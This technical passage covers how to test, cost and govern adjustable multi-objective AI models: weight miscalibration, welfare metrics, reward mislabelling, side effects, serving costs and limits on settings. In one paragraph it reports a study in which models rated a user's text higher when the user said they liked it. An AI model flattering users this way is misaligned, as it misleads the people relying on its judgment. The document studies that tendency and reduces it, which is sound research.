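The delivered policy is still on the Pareto front and its Nash welfare is only 3% below the maximum, but the worse-off group loses almost a fifth of its return. Any smooth front has this property because, for a small move along the front near the point of highest welfare, one group's weighted gain is about equal to the other's weighted loss. Welfare therefore hardly changes, while each group's return changes a lot.

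The effective exponent p can be calculated from the earlier formula, in which the ratio of the weights equals (J_1/J_2)^(p−1). Here the weights have a ratio of 0.714 and the returns a ratio of 2.857, so p = 1 + ln 0.714/ln 2.857, or about 0.68. The deployer requested Nash welfare (p = 0), but the effective exponent is closer to that of the plain mean (p = 1).

### A test protocol

The following steps would catch this error:

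1. Choose the settings and a set of held-out cases before looking at any results. For a continuous setting, use an even grid that includes both extremes, and run the same cases at every point.
2. Record each group's average return at each setting, with a confidence interval, and compute welfare scores only afterwards.
3. Check that the returns move in the right direction as the setting changes.
4. Check whether the policy for one setting would serve another setting's request better than that setting's own policy does.
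5. Train specialists at several settings that played no part in developing the model, and compare their returns with the model's, group by group.
6. Estimate the effective setting for each request.
7. Repeat the measurements with other scorers, and with models trained from other random seeds.

With two groups, raising a group's weight should never lower its return, but with three or more it can, even if every policy is optimal. Suppose there are only two policies, which give three groups returns of (5, 0, 5) and (1, 5, 0). The first policy is best for weights of (0.3, 0, 0.7) and the second for (0.35, 0.65, 0), so group 1's return falls from 5 to 1 even though its weight rises. A tester can avoid this by changing one weight at a time and keeping the others in the same proportion to each other.

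Comparing the settings with each other works for any number of groups and needs no specialists. If the policy with returns J is the best for weights w, then w·J is at least as high as w·J′ for the returns J′ at every other setting. The model in the example fails this check at (0.3, 0.7), where its policy has a weighted return of 4.50 but the policy it produces for (0.1, 0.9) would score 4.61 at the same weights. Specialists are still needed because a model may pass this check without producing the best policy at any setting.

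To estimate effective weights, let V(w) be the highest weighted return that any known policy, including the specialists, achieves at weights w. The effective weights are those at which the shortfall V(w) − w·J is smallest. If that shortfall is zero, the model has produced a good policy for the wrong weights. Any remaining shortfall is lost performance. The effective exponent is the p at which W_p(J)/W*(p) is highest. For example, returns of (7.37, 2.58) are 90% of what the model delivered above, so their effective exponent is again 0.68, with a ratio of 0.90. With few specialists, a range of settings may fit equally well, and the tester should then report the range.

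The test also needs enough cases to detect the gap of 0.67. If the difference between the model's and the specialist's scores for group 2 has a standard deviation of 5 across cases, about 440 cases give an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level.

### What the usual measures leave out

Published comparisons mostly rely on a few summary measures:

- Hypervolume is the area or volume of returns that the model's policies cover together, starting from a chosen reference point.
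- Expected utility takes, for each weighting, the highest weighted return among all the model's policies, and averages the results.
- The inner product averages the weighted return of the policy that the model actually delivers at each weighting.
- The lowest weighted return belongs to the weighting that the model serves worst, and the preference gap is the difference between the highest and the lowest.

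(The names vary. Huang and colleagues use "expected utility" for what others call the inner product.)

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that such measures can't show whether changing the weights changes behaviour as intended. They propose also measuring the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return, which is 1 if the return always rises with the weight.

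The table shows all six measures for four imaginary models on the ellipse, at 11 weightings from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with the reference point at (0, 0). The first model always delivers the best policy for the requested weights. The second moves every request halfway towards equal weights, as above. The third swaps the two weights, and the fourth gives both groups 4.47 whatever the request.

| Measure | Faithful | Halfway to equal | Swapped | Ignores the setting |
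|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 36.5 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 20.0 |
| Expected utility | 6.35 | 6.22 | 6.35 | 4.47 |
| Inner product | 6.35 | 6.15 | 3.30 | 4.47 |
| Lowest weighted return | 4.47 | 4.07 | 0.00 | 4.47 |
| Preference gap | 5.53 | 5.80 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | −1 | undefined |

The swapped model matches the requested setting only at equal weights, yet it has the same hypervolume and expected utility as the faithful one. Shuffling the 11 policies so that every label is wrong would not change either measure, because hypervolume doesn't depend on labels and expected utility is calculated from the best policy for each weighting, whatever its label.

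The inner product detects the swap. *UniARM* (2026), a paper on adjusting models during generation, follows the usual interpretation and treats a higher inner product as better alignment with the user's preferences. But the measure combines how well a model follows the setting with its general quality. A model that always delivers the equal-weights policy scores 5.59, while one that follows every setting exactly but earns 15% less at every setting scores 5.40.

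The model that ignores its setting has a perfect preference gap and ties for the highest minimum weighted return. Lee and colleagues, who report both measures for MAESTRO, warn that a model can have a small gap because it ignores its setting. In their summarisation results, the best method depends on the measure. MAESTRO does best on hypervolume, Panacea on the inner product, Bone Soups on the minimum weighted return and Rewards-in-Context on the preference gap.

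The halfway model is the hardest to detect. Its rank correlation is perfect, and it loses only 3 to 4% on hypervolume and the inner product, a loss that slightly worse training could also explain. To find the error, evaluators have to compare each group's returns with those of the best known policy.

Hypervolume can also reward a policy that ignores its weights. If a tester computes it from single runs instead of averages, such a policy can score well because its behavior varies from run to run, scattering its results along the front. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which introduces a set of resource-allocation tasks, similarly notes that an agent can achieve a high hypervolume by coming close to the front only some of the time. Hayes and colleagues note that hypervolume also gives credit for policies that add nothing for anyone who uses a weighted sum. In the opening example, A, B and C cover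 an area of 39. Adding D, with returns of (8, 3), raises this to 40, although no weights make D the best.

### Is there a trade-off to follow?

If the returns hardly change across settings, the model may be ignoring the requested setting, or the objectives may not conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether two quick measurements made before training can predict which objectives a model can improve together. The first, the conflict rate, is the share of answer pairs on which the two objectives prefer different answers. The second, the score correlation, is the correlation between the two objectives' scores for the starting model's answers to a set of prompts.

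They used MODPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that takes a weight w on the first objective and trains a separate model for each weight. The first objective was always helpfulness. The second came from HelpSteer, where people scored the answers, or from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored them. For verbosity, they trained towards both longer and shorter answers, so the seven pairs of objectives give eight cases. The table's last column compares average scores after the models answered the same prompts with repetition control, which penalises repeated words and blocks repeated four-token sequences.

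| Second objective | Labels | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improve | With repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Human | 0.98 | 3% | All | All |
| Coherence | Human | 0.91 | 7% | All | All |
| Complexity | Human | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 | All |
| Longer answers | Human | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 | All |
| Shorter answers | Human | 0.16 | 77% | None | None |
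| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None | All, narrowly |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None | All |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None | None |

Without repetition control, the predictions were right for the human-labelled data. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, and making answers shorter made them less helpful. The predictions failed on the GPT-4-labelled data, where all three pairs of objectives looked compatible but the second objective in each pair got worse at every weight.

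Tsoi and Dönmez attribute much of this failure to long, repetitive answers. The UltraFeedback models wrote up to about 970 words per answer, compared with 234 for the starting model, and in the worst cases more than 95% of answers repeated a four-word sequence. Repetition control cut the length of these models' answers by more than half and raised both scores by over 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On HelpSteer, it also halved the length but hardly changed the average scores.

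They conclude that repetition explains at least part of the apparent conflict, but they can't tell whether the new answers are better or the reward model just gives repetitive answers lower scores. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, and its training data included HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

The last column also weakens the success on the human-labelled data. Scores for complexity and longer answers now improve together with helpfulness at every weight, although the measurements had suggested little compatibility. This column has no significance test, and the gains in honesty are at most 0.018. A conflict rate of 77% still goes with a clear trade-off, but rates around 20% occur both with and without one. A builder can use a very high rate as evidence that a control is worth offering, but should test the control when the rate is intermediate.

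Even the choice of training data changed the effect of a given weight. When Tsoi and Dönmez discarded examples longer than 2,048 tokens, the correctness model at w = 0.6 was clearly more helpful than the starting model, but when they lowered the cutoff to 512 tokens, it was slightly less helpful. Training the second objective's reward model only on conflicting pairs also changed the results, but did not by itself produce a trade-off. A tester should therefore report answer length and repetition alongside the scores at every setting.

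### How good a yardstick is direct training?

Tsoi and Dönmez also measured how well a few stored models can replace one trained at the requested weight. They trained models to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For weights in between, they either used the nearest stored model, choosing the one with the lower weight in a tie, or averaged the LoRA adapters of the two neighbours. Each cell gives the helpfulness score (higher is better), then the harm score (lower is better).

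| Weight on helpfulness | Trained directly | Merged | Nearest stored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −0.90 / −0.29 | −2.24 / −2.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 1.41 / 4.37 | 0.99 / 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 3.51 / 8.09 | 2.42 / 5.82 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 5.09 / 10.86 | 4.47 / 9.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 6.81 / 12.42 | 5.80 / 11.76 |

At weights other than 0.5, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 in helpfulness and 1.18 in harm. The nearest stored models differed by 1.06 and 2.32. With only three stored models, at weights 0, 0.5 and 1, the differences grew to 2.01 and 2.79. The test found no clear difference between the merged and directly trained models in 5 of 10 comparisons, and between the nearest and directly trained models in 2 of 10. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that both shortcuts are useful but neither reliably reproduces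 the results of direct training.

The directly trained models are an unreliable standard, though. The one at 0.7 is both less helpful and more harmful than the stored model at 0.6, so it can't be the best available for its weight. Likewise, the model at 0.9 is worse on both measures than the one at 0.8, and the model at 0.1 is worse on both than the one at 0.2, which scores 0.99 and 2.10. At 0.7, the merged model is far more helpful than the direct one and only slightly more harmful, yet the comparison counts the whole difference as a gap.

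Each model comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of these results. The experiments also use 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, test merging only at the midpoint between neighbours, and rely entirely on reward-model scores. The protocol should use several seeds for each specialist and compare the model with the best known policy at each setting, whichever method produced it.

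### Errors that start in the rewards

Even a perfectly trained model will follow the wrong setting if its rewards don't represent the intended objectives. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study how this can happen when a system learns several objectives from a single set of comparisons. In each comparison, a person can prefer one of two options, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective.

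Answers of "incomparable" show that the objectives conflict, but not by how much. Larger conflicts judged by a less sensitive person would produce exactly the same answers as smaller conflicts judged by a more sensitive one. The developer therefore has to assume a sensitivity. If the assumed value is twice the true one, the system may learn two mixtures of the true objectives u_1 and u_2:

0.75·u_1 + 0.25·u_2 and 0.25·u_1 + 0.75·u_2.

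A request for (0.33, 0.67) then puts a weight of 0.33 × 0.75 + 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.42 on the first true objective, the same error as in the opening example. In general, if there are n objectives and the true sensitivity is c times the assumed one, a requested weight w_i produces an effective weight of 1/n + c·(w_i − 1/n).

The comparisons also don't show which objective is which, so the system may learn two objectives in swapped order. With three or more, infinitely many rotations fit the data equally well, so a request for one set of weights can produce the policy for a very different set. Only a request for equal weights is always safe from this error. Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives, every policy found this way is still optimal for some true weighting, so measuring how close the policies are to the Pareto front would not reveal the error. Their results assume a particular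 model of how people answer and rewards that are linear in known features. A developer who collects separate comparisons for each group knows which reward belongs to which group, but still has the earlier problem of comparing the rewards' units.

If the tester scores the policies with the same learned rewards, the mislabelled model will appear to follow the requested setting perfectly. The protocol's other scorers, such as measured outcomes or new ratings from members of each group, therefore have to be independent of the training data. Even a second set of reward models can help. When Lee and colleagues rescored answers with held-out models, Rewards-in-Context's scores collapsed.

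Random scoring errors limit what a higher weight can achieve. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) scored candidate answers on many behaviours, changed the weights of some behaviours and trained models on the answers that then scored highest. A larger penalty on sycophancy greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the models' tendency to rate a text higher when the user said they liked it. The researchers attribute part of the remaining tendency to grading errors, because a sycophantic answer can still be selected if the grader mistakenly gives it a low sycophancy score. Averaging several gradings would help more than raising the penalty further.

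Random errors in measured returns bias the welfare estimate downward when the welfare function is strongly averse to inequality. Suppose two groups both have a true return of 10, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the mean of the two measurements is correct, the geometric mean is about 0.025 too low, and the minimum is 1/√π, or 0.56, too low because it always takes the lower measurement. With ten equal groups, the minimum would be 1.54 too low on average.

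This bias can reverse the ranking of two policies. A policy with true returns of (5, 5) has an average measured minimum of 4.44, while one with true returns of (4.6, 8) has 4.60, because errors seldom change which of the second policy's groups looks worse off. At p = −∞, a tester would tend to pick the second policy, even though its worst-off group has a lower true return.

Averaging each group's return over more cases before taking the minimum reduces the bias. With 100 times as many independent cases, it falls from 0.56 to 0.056. A tester can also use half the cases to identify the worst-off group and the other half to measure its return. Neither remedy helps a developer who trains on the minimum of each answer's scores, as under ESR, because the error then arises before any averaging.

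### Side effects

A model may move too far or not far enough in the requested direction, or it may also change something else. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures these two kinds of error separately for language models that rewrite texts. It describes a text by its reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A request is a move from the source text z_0 to a target z*, and the model's actual output is ẑ.

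They split the error z* − ẑ into a part along the requested direction and a part perpendicular to it. They measure miscalibration as the first part divided by the length of the requested move, and side effects as the second part divided by the length of the actual move.

To apply this to the opening example, we take the equal-weights policy, with returns of (8.94, 2.24), as the source. The requested returns were (7.07, 3.54). The model moved 43% of the way there, so its miscalibration is 0.57. The side effects are only 0.09, and the curve of the front explains them.

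In 2,048 rewriting requests, language models did much worse on side effects. Llama-3.3-70B had a median total error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random targets. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 series reduced miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.46. Some miscalibration is unavoidable because the requests used imprecise words such as "slightly" and "much". But the side-effect measure was still 0.72 for Llama-3.3-70B, so most of the change in a typical rewrite was in directions the request did not ask for. Rewording the prompt did not help, but choosing the best of many attempts did. Reinforcement learning on two of the attributes worked about as well as choosing the best of 128 attempts, though side effects remained.

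Chang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. Their measure also needs adjusting for welfare tests. Reading difficulty and formality can in principle change independently, so a change in one when only the other was requested is an error. But when groups compete for the same budget, a gain for one has to affect another, so the target should be the returns that a specialist achieves at the requested setting.

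Some side effects fall outside the listed objectives. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness, some models also gave more liberal answers to political questions, although the effect was modest overall. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes checking language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability alongside the behaviour that a control is meant to change. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains that pushing a model towards a target at the expense of its general competence often makes its answers incoherent or makes them break instructions, which hides the intended change when testers judge it by the output. Testers should therefore run these checks at the extreme settings as well as at the default one.

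### Correcting a setting by remapping

Remapping corrects wrong labels without retraining, as the earlier lookup tables do. The tester measures the effective weight at a grid of requests, fits a curve that never falls, and inverts it to find the input that produces each desired setting. For the model in the opening example, an input of w acts as 0.25 + 0.5·w, so the system should send 0.17 when a deployer asks for 0.33. The tester then checks the correction on fresh cases and on settings between the grid points. The same method makes the swapped model fully usable by reversing its labels.

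*Where Paths Split* (2026) gives an example of such response curves for moral reasoning. The input is the requested weight on utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, rather than duty-based reasoning. With the paper's method, the weight that a Llama model expressed stayed close to the requested one. A competing method worked well at one end of the scale but produced too strong a response at the other. Remapping can correct this error as long as the expressed weight keeps rising with the requested one.

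Remapping can't extend the range of behaviour. When pushed all the way towards utilitarian reasoning, a Vicuna model in the same experiments reached only 0.61, against 0.84 for Llama. If 0.61 is its maximum, no input will produce 0.8. The halfway model is also limited, because its effective weights on group 1 run only from 0.25 to 0.75, which covers exponents from 1 down to about −2.8. Maximising the minimum requires a weight of 0.20, and the closest available policy gives the worse-off group 4.16 instead of 4.47.

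Remapping also can't recover lost performance. It only selects among policies the model already produces, so it fails where the best policy isn't one of them, as in the earlier merging example, where no blend of the two specialists was optimal. If the behaviour jumps from one policy to another, no input will produce the compromises in between. Where the response curve is almost flat, small measurement errors cause large errors in the corrected input.

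An average can also hide opposite errors. Suppose that when a deployer asks for p = 0, the model maximises the plain mean in half the cases and the minimum in the other half, with the same ellipse in both. The average returns are (6.71, 3.35), which have the same ratio as the correct (7.07, 3.54). The effective exponent is therefore exactly 0 and there is nothing to remap, but the model loses 5% of Nash welfare, and group 2 gets 2.24 instead of 3.54 in half the cases. To detect these errors, the tester has to estimate the effective setting separately for different kinds of case, and correcting them would require a separate curve for each.

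## What an adjustable model costs to train, serve and check

Training specialist models and testing dozens of settings can take far more work than training the adjustable model. A builder deciding whether to offer a choice of settings should therefore estimate four things separately: the work needed to train the model, to serve it and to check it, and the performance lost by making it adjustable.

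### Training

Training costs roughly the number of runs times the cost of one run. Lee and colleagues measured this cost for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails by training LoRA adapters for LLaMA-2-7B, using only the 80 GB A100 graphics processor (GPU).

| Method | What the developer trains | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 11 models, one per weighting | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 specialists | 18.53 |
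| Bone Soups | 2 models on mixed rewards | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 model, with extra stages or passes | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1 model, with extra stages or passes | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 model, in one pass | 8.95 |

The separate models and the soups' specialists each take 9.27 hours per run, so MAESTRO takes about as many hours to train as one specialist. K separate models would take about 9.3·K hours, and a soup for n objectives about 9.3·n. A conditioned model therefore needs less training time than either as soon as anyone needs a second setting. The training time for a stored list includes every optimisation, not just the ones that produced the policies kept. PALM's six-model list for three objectives took 14 optimisations, which would total 130 hours if each were a training run like these.

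Karouzos and Aletras found the same pattern when they counted generated answers instead of hours. LambdaMix and the prompt-conditioned model were each trained on 32,000 answers, while the two specialists used for merging took 64,000 in total and a set of five specialists took 160,000.

Both comparisons leave out much of the total cost. Lee and colleagues used ready-made reward models, whereas a builder who wants a reward model for each group has to collect preference comparisons and train the models. That cost is the same for every method, so including it would make the methods look more alike.

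Tuning is another omission. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea, and running all three trials to the end would take 61 hours. For MO-ODPO they also varied two other quantities, and a full grid would need 18 runs. Bone Soups gave a collapsed front for some mixtures of the training rewards, including the one its original paper recommended, so a builder may have to train the ingredient models more than once.

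These hours are also for a small model and one pair of objectives. If cost grows in proportion to size, the same schedule on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 90 hours for MAESTRO and 1,020 for the separate models, so the saving would grow from 93 hours to 930. It is an open question whether a single pass would still be enough for a larger model or for five objectives.

### Serving

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, and one read can serve every request in a batch. The cost of serving therefore depends on how much the server keeps in memory, how many forward passes each token takes, and whether requests with different settings can share a batch.

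Preference weights are easiest to serve when they are in the prompt. All requests use the same model, so they can share a batch, and the only overhead is a slightly longer prompt. Many servers save and reuse the computation for an opening that prompts share, but only up to the first difference. MAESTRO's prompts open with the weights, so requests at different settings can't share the computation for the instructions that follow. Karouzos and Aletras's prompt-conditioned model avoids this problem because the preference weights come at the end of its prompts.

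Adapters take little memory. LambdaMix's two adapters add 13.2 million parameters to a 9-billion-parameter model, or about 26 MB on top of 18 GB at two bytes per parameter. If everyone uses the same setting, the server can add the mixed adapters to the base model's parameters before it starts taking requests. The model then runs at its original speed, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains for a single adapter.

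When the settings differ within a batch, the server has to keep the adapters separate. It could mix one adapter per setting in advance, but the overhead then rises with the number of settings in use. In tests reported in *LoRazor* (2026), a batch of 256 requests to Mistral-7B took 35.7 milliseconds per token with 8 distinct adapters and 80.0 with 128. Part of the increase arose because the serving software reserved GPU work for all 256 requests for every adapter. Reserving it only for the requests that used each adapter cut the adapters' running time by 28.6% at 128 adapters. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) describes a related technique that groups requests sharing an adapter and computes each group together.

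LambdaMix allows a better solution because its mixture is a weighted sum of the adapters' outputs. The server can run every request through the same n adapters, then apply each request's weights to the results. With three objectives, the batch uses three adapters, however many settings the requests use. Software that expects one adapter per request would need some changes.

Fully merged models are the hardest to serve at many settings at once. Each setting has its own parameters, so requests at different settings can't share a batch, and the server must either keep every blend loaded or merge on demand. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that requests to an image-generation service took 39.2 seconds on average with one adapter and 23.6 with none. The paper attributes the difference mainly to loading and merging, though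 the two kinds of request may also differ in other ways. If each merge added 15.6 seconds, a deployer who changed the setting with every request would add that delay to each one, while changing it every thousand requests would add an average of 0.016 seconds per request.

Mixing the specialists' predictions, as Shi and colleagues do, takes one pass per specialist for every token. Requests with different settings can share these passes, because the server applies the preference weights only when it combines the predictions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that loading several models takes extra memory, and reduce this requirement by using adapters on a shared base model or by spreading the models over several machines.

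Suppose a server holds a 14 GB model with 7 billion parameters and a 13 MB adapter for each of three objectives. Ten requests arrive together, all with different settings. The last column shows how much data the GPU has to read to generate the next token for each request.

| Method | Memory for parameters | Passes per token for each request | Can the ten requests share a batch? | Parameters read |
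|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 14 GB | 1 | Yes | 14 GB |
| Three shared adapters | 14.04 GB | 1, plus three small adapter steps | Yes | 14.04 GB |
| Four stored full models | 56 GB | 1 | Only if they use the same model | up to 56 GB |
| Ten merged full models | 140 GB | 1 | No | 140 GB |
| Mixed predictions, three full specialists | 42 GB | 3 | Yes | 42 GB |
| Mixed predictions, three adapters | 14.04 GB | 3 | Yes | 14.04 GB |

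In the last row, the server can treat the ten requests as a batch of 30, so it reads the base model once but does three times the computation. It also needs three times the working memory, because each specialist processes the text differently. For ten requests of 1,000 tokens each, LLaMA-2-7B needs about 5 GB of working memory, and three specialists need about 16 GB.

The merged models do badly here only because the ten requests use ten different settings. If all ten requests used the same setting, one merged model would need 14 GB and a single pass, the same as a fixed model.

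### Lost performance

The loss that matters is the loss at the settings people use. At weights w, this is the shortfall from the test protocol, V(w) − w·J, calculated with a specialist for w included among the known policies. If a share q(w) of requests uses weights w, the average loss is the sum of q(w)·(V(w) − w·J) over all the weights used. If the setting is an exponent instead of weights, the builder can compare power means in the same way.

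The specialist should start from the same model as the adjustable one and have the same penalty for moving away from it. The penalty then limits both models to a similar extent, so the difference between them mostly reflects what is lost by sharing one model between settings. Lee and colleagues note that the largest gap on a grid of settings is only a lower bound on the largest gap anywhere, since the worst setting may lie between grid points.

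A negative loss means the specialist needs more training, as in the earlier comparison of LambdaMix with its specialists. With equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, the loss against the better of two specialists was −0.64 after each model had learned from 32,000 answers.

The builder can decide whether flexibility is worth the loss by comparing the adjustable model with one fixed compromise. On the earlier ellipse, a model fixed at p = 0 gives returns of (7.07, 3.54). For a deployer who wanted the plain mean (p = 1), its weighted return is 5.30, against a best of 5.59. For one who wanted the highest minimum, its weighted return is 4.24, against a best of 4.47. Both fall short by 5.1%, so if deployers are split between those two settings, an adjustable model is better as long as it loses less than 5.1% at each.

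But if nine deployers in ten want p = 0 and the tenth wants one of the extremes, the fixed model's average loss is only 0.5%, and an adjustable model that loses 2% at every setting does worse. The builder could also use a specialist for p = 0 and the adjustable model for everything else, which lowers the average loss to 0.2% but requires one more training run.

A small loss in the average can hide a large loss for one group. When a deployer asks for the highest minimum, the fixed model gives the worse-off group 3.54 instead of 4.47, a loss of 21%.

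### Checking

Each setting is in effect a different system, because a model that is safe and fair at one setting may be neither at another. Karouzos and Aletras accordingly recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment. With n objectives and weights in steps of 1/m, the number of settings is

(m + n − 1)! / (m! · (n − 1)!).

The table also shows how many answers a tester would need at 440 cases per setting, the number that the earlier example required.

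| Objectives | Settings, steps of 0.2 | Settings, steps of 0.1 | Answers, steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 4,840 |
| 3 | 21 | 66 | 29,040 |
| 4 | 56 | 286 | 125,840 |
| 5 | 126 | 1,001 | 440,440 |

For three objectives, the test needs almost as many answers as LambdaMix's training run used. Generating them takes little compute, but judging them may take a lot of time. A person spending two minutes on each answer would need 968 hours to read them all, while MAESTRO's training took nine GPU hours.

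Even with this many cases, a tester would miss rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 answers at each setting, or 198,000 for 66 settings. A tester who runs one test per setting at the 5% significance level should also expect about three false alarms across the 66 settings if the model has no faults.

A coarser grid saves work but can miss bad settings. Karouzos and Aletras give the scores of three LambdaMix answers to a question about manipulative marketing. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8. A tester who checked only the two extremes would have missed the least harmless answer, even though the model's average harmlessness never rose as the weight on harmlessness fell. Published tests are often coarse too. Lee and colleagues,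 for example, used 13 weightings for three objectives.

The cheapest remedy is to offer fewer settings. Kim and colleagues note that human review and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) are expensive for each candidate model, so they recommend a short list of settings even for methods that can change the weights without further training. Letting deployers choose a single exponent instead of a weight for each group also reduces the number of settings to check. With ten groups, a grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 92,378 settings, compared with eleven for a menu of eleven exponents.

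Developers have to repeat some of the checks after an update. If they retrain a conditioned model, they have to recheck every setting. If they replace one of three specialists in a blend, they have to recheck the 55 of the 66 settings that give it some weight. If they replace one policy on a stored list, they have to recheck only that policy.

### Which approach to choose

A few stored policies are often a better choice than they appear from GPU hours alone, because checking can cost far more than training. Five specialists would take about 46 GPU hours to train at the rate above, and people could test all five thoroughly.

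How often the setting changes affects checking as well as serving. If a council reviews its priorities once a year, the developer can check each new setting shortly before it is used, without checking the rest of the grid. If users choose a setting with every request, the developer has to check the whole range in advance.

The limits in the table are rules of thumb. A blend must also pass the earlier comparison with directly trained models, and it is less likely to pass when the groups' interests conflict strongly. If the blend fails, the developer can train a conditioned model such as LambdaMix and merge its adapters at the chosen setting.

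| Settings needed | Objectives | How often the setting changes | Approach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any number | Almost never | One fixed model | No loss from sharing, and only one system to check |
| Two to five | Any number | Any frequency | A few stored policies, preferably as adapters | People can test every policy |
| Many | Two or three | With every request | A conditioned model, with weights in the prompt or in shared adapters | One training run, and different settings can share a batch |
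| Many possible, one in use at a time | Any number | Monthly or less | A blend, merged once per change | It runs like a fixed model, and each new setting needs only one check |
| Many | Four or more | With every request | A conditioned model with a short menu of exponents or weightings | The full grid is too large to check |

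## Deciding which settings a deployer may use

A developer who has built and tested an adjustable system still has to decide whether to offer the setting, what range to allow, what the default should be, who may change it and what to record.

### Whether to offer a setting

A setting is worth offering only if the groups' interests conflict and the people choosing it have some right to settle the conflict. When two objectives reinforce each other, one well-trained model can serve both, and Tsoi and Dönmez call a control over them "a false choice". They would let the people affected decide which trade-offs to offer. Deployers have no right to choose when a law or contract has already fixed the priorities. If a funder requires a health programme to contact the poorest mothers first, a control that lets staff change the order only makes it easier to break the rule.

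The developer also has to establish whose interests the setting affects. If one user asks for shorter answers, the system can shorten hers without changing anyone else's. This kind of personalisation doesn't settle any conflict between people. In the ARMMAN programme, health workers can make only a limited number of calls, so calling one mother means not calling another, and somebody has to choose one setting for all of them.

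Letting everyone submit a setting and combining the results doesn't avoid that choice. Take the earlier ellipse, (J_1/10)² + (J_2/5)² = 1, and suppose that 60% of people belong to group 1, 40% belong to group 2, and everyone asks for all the weight to go to their own group. The average request is (0.6, 0.4), which gives returns of (9.49, 1.58). The median request is (1, 0), which gives (10, 0). Equal weights would have given (8.94, 2.24). A developer who picks the average or the median has therefore picked a welfare rule. (The average happens to maximise the total over individuals, if each return is the average for a member of that group.)

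A personal setting can also affect people other than the user. Someone who turns down the weight on harmlessness may get a fuller answer about how to track an ex-partner's phone, and the ex-partner had no say in that setting. Individual controls are safest for qualities like length and tone, where the user bears the consequences.

### Requirements that stay outside the weights

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. So a requirement that no deployer should trade away doesn't belong in the sum. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that when a weight balances helpfulness against harmlessness, anyone can shift it towards helpfulness and get less safe answers. They saw this in the harm scores of their own stored models.

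The alternative is to maximise the weighted sum subject to a constraint, such as J_2 ≥ 3. On the ellipse, any weight on group 1 up to 0.4 already satisfies this constraint, and every higher weight now gives (8, 3). A common training method is to add a multiplier λ to group 2's weight and raise λ until the constraint holds. The right λ is 0.25 at weights of (0.5, 0.5) but 1.0 at (0.8, 0.2). If a developer tunes λ at equal weights and then keeps it fixed, a deployer who asks for (0.8, 0.2) gets a return of only 1.35 for group 2.

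A constraint on an average can't rule out individual answers. Thousands of harmless answers can offset one that explains how to make a weapon. To prohibit such answers, the developer needs a check on every answer, such as a filter that doesn't take the setting as an input. The setting still affects how many dangerous answers get past the filter. If the model writes a dangerous answer to one request in a thousand and the filter catches 99% of those answers, one request in 100,000 gets a dangerous answer. At a setting where the model writes dangerous answers ten times as often, that rises to one in 10,000.

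### The range and the default

The permitted range should include only settings at which the model has passed its tests and meets every constraint. The range can't replace the constraints, because it may stop enforcing them when conditions change. On the ellipse, capping group 1's weight at 0.4 keeps group 2's return at 3 or more. If the most that group 2 can get falls from 5 to 2.5, the same cap lets its return drop to 0.88, and the system gives no warning. With an explicit constraint of J_2 ≥ 3, the system has no valid policy and can raise an alarm.

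Deployers who never change the setting use the default, so a developer who leaves the trade-off to be chosen after training still chooses it for them. Publishing the default with each group's measured returns at least lets people object to it.

Some researchers would rather compute it. Users often struggle to say how honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should balance in, say, a question about a sensitive political topic, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, point out. Their remedy is a small network that proposes weights for each prompt. They take answers that labellers preferred, score each with every reward model, and convert the scores r_1, …, r_n into target weights

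w_i = exp(r_i/τ) / (exp(r_1/τ) + … + exp(r_n/τ)),

where τ controls how evenly the weight spreads. The network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

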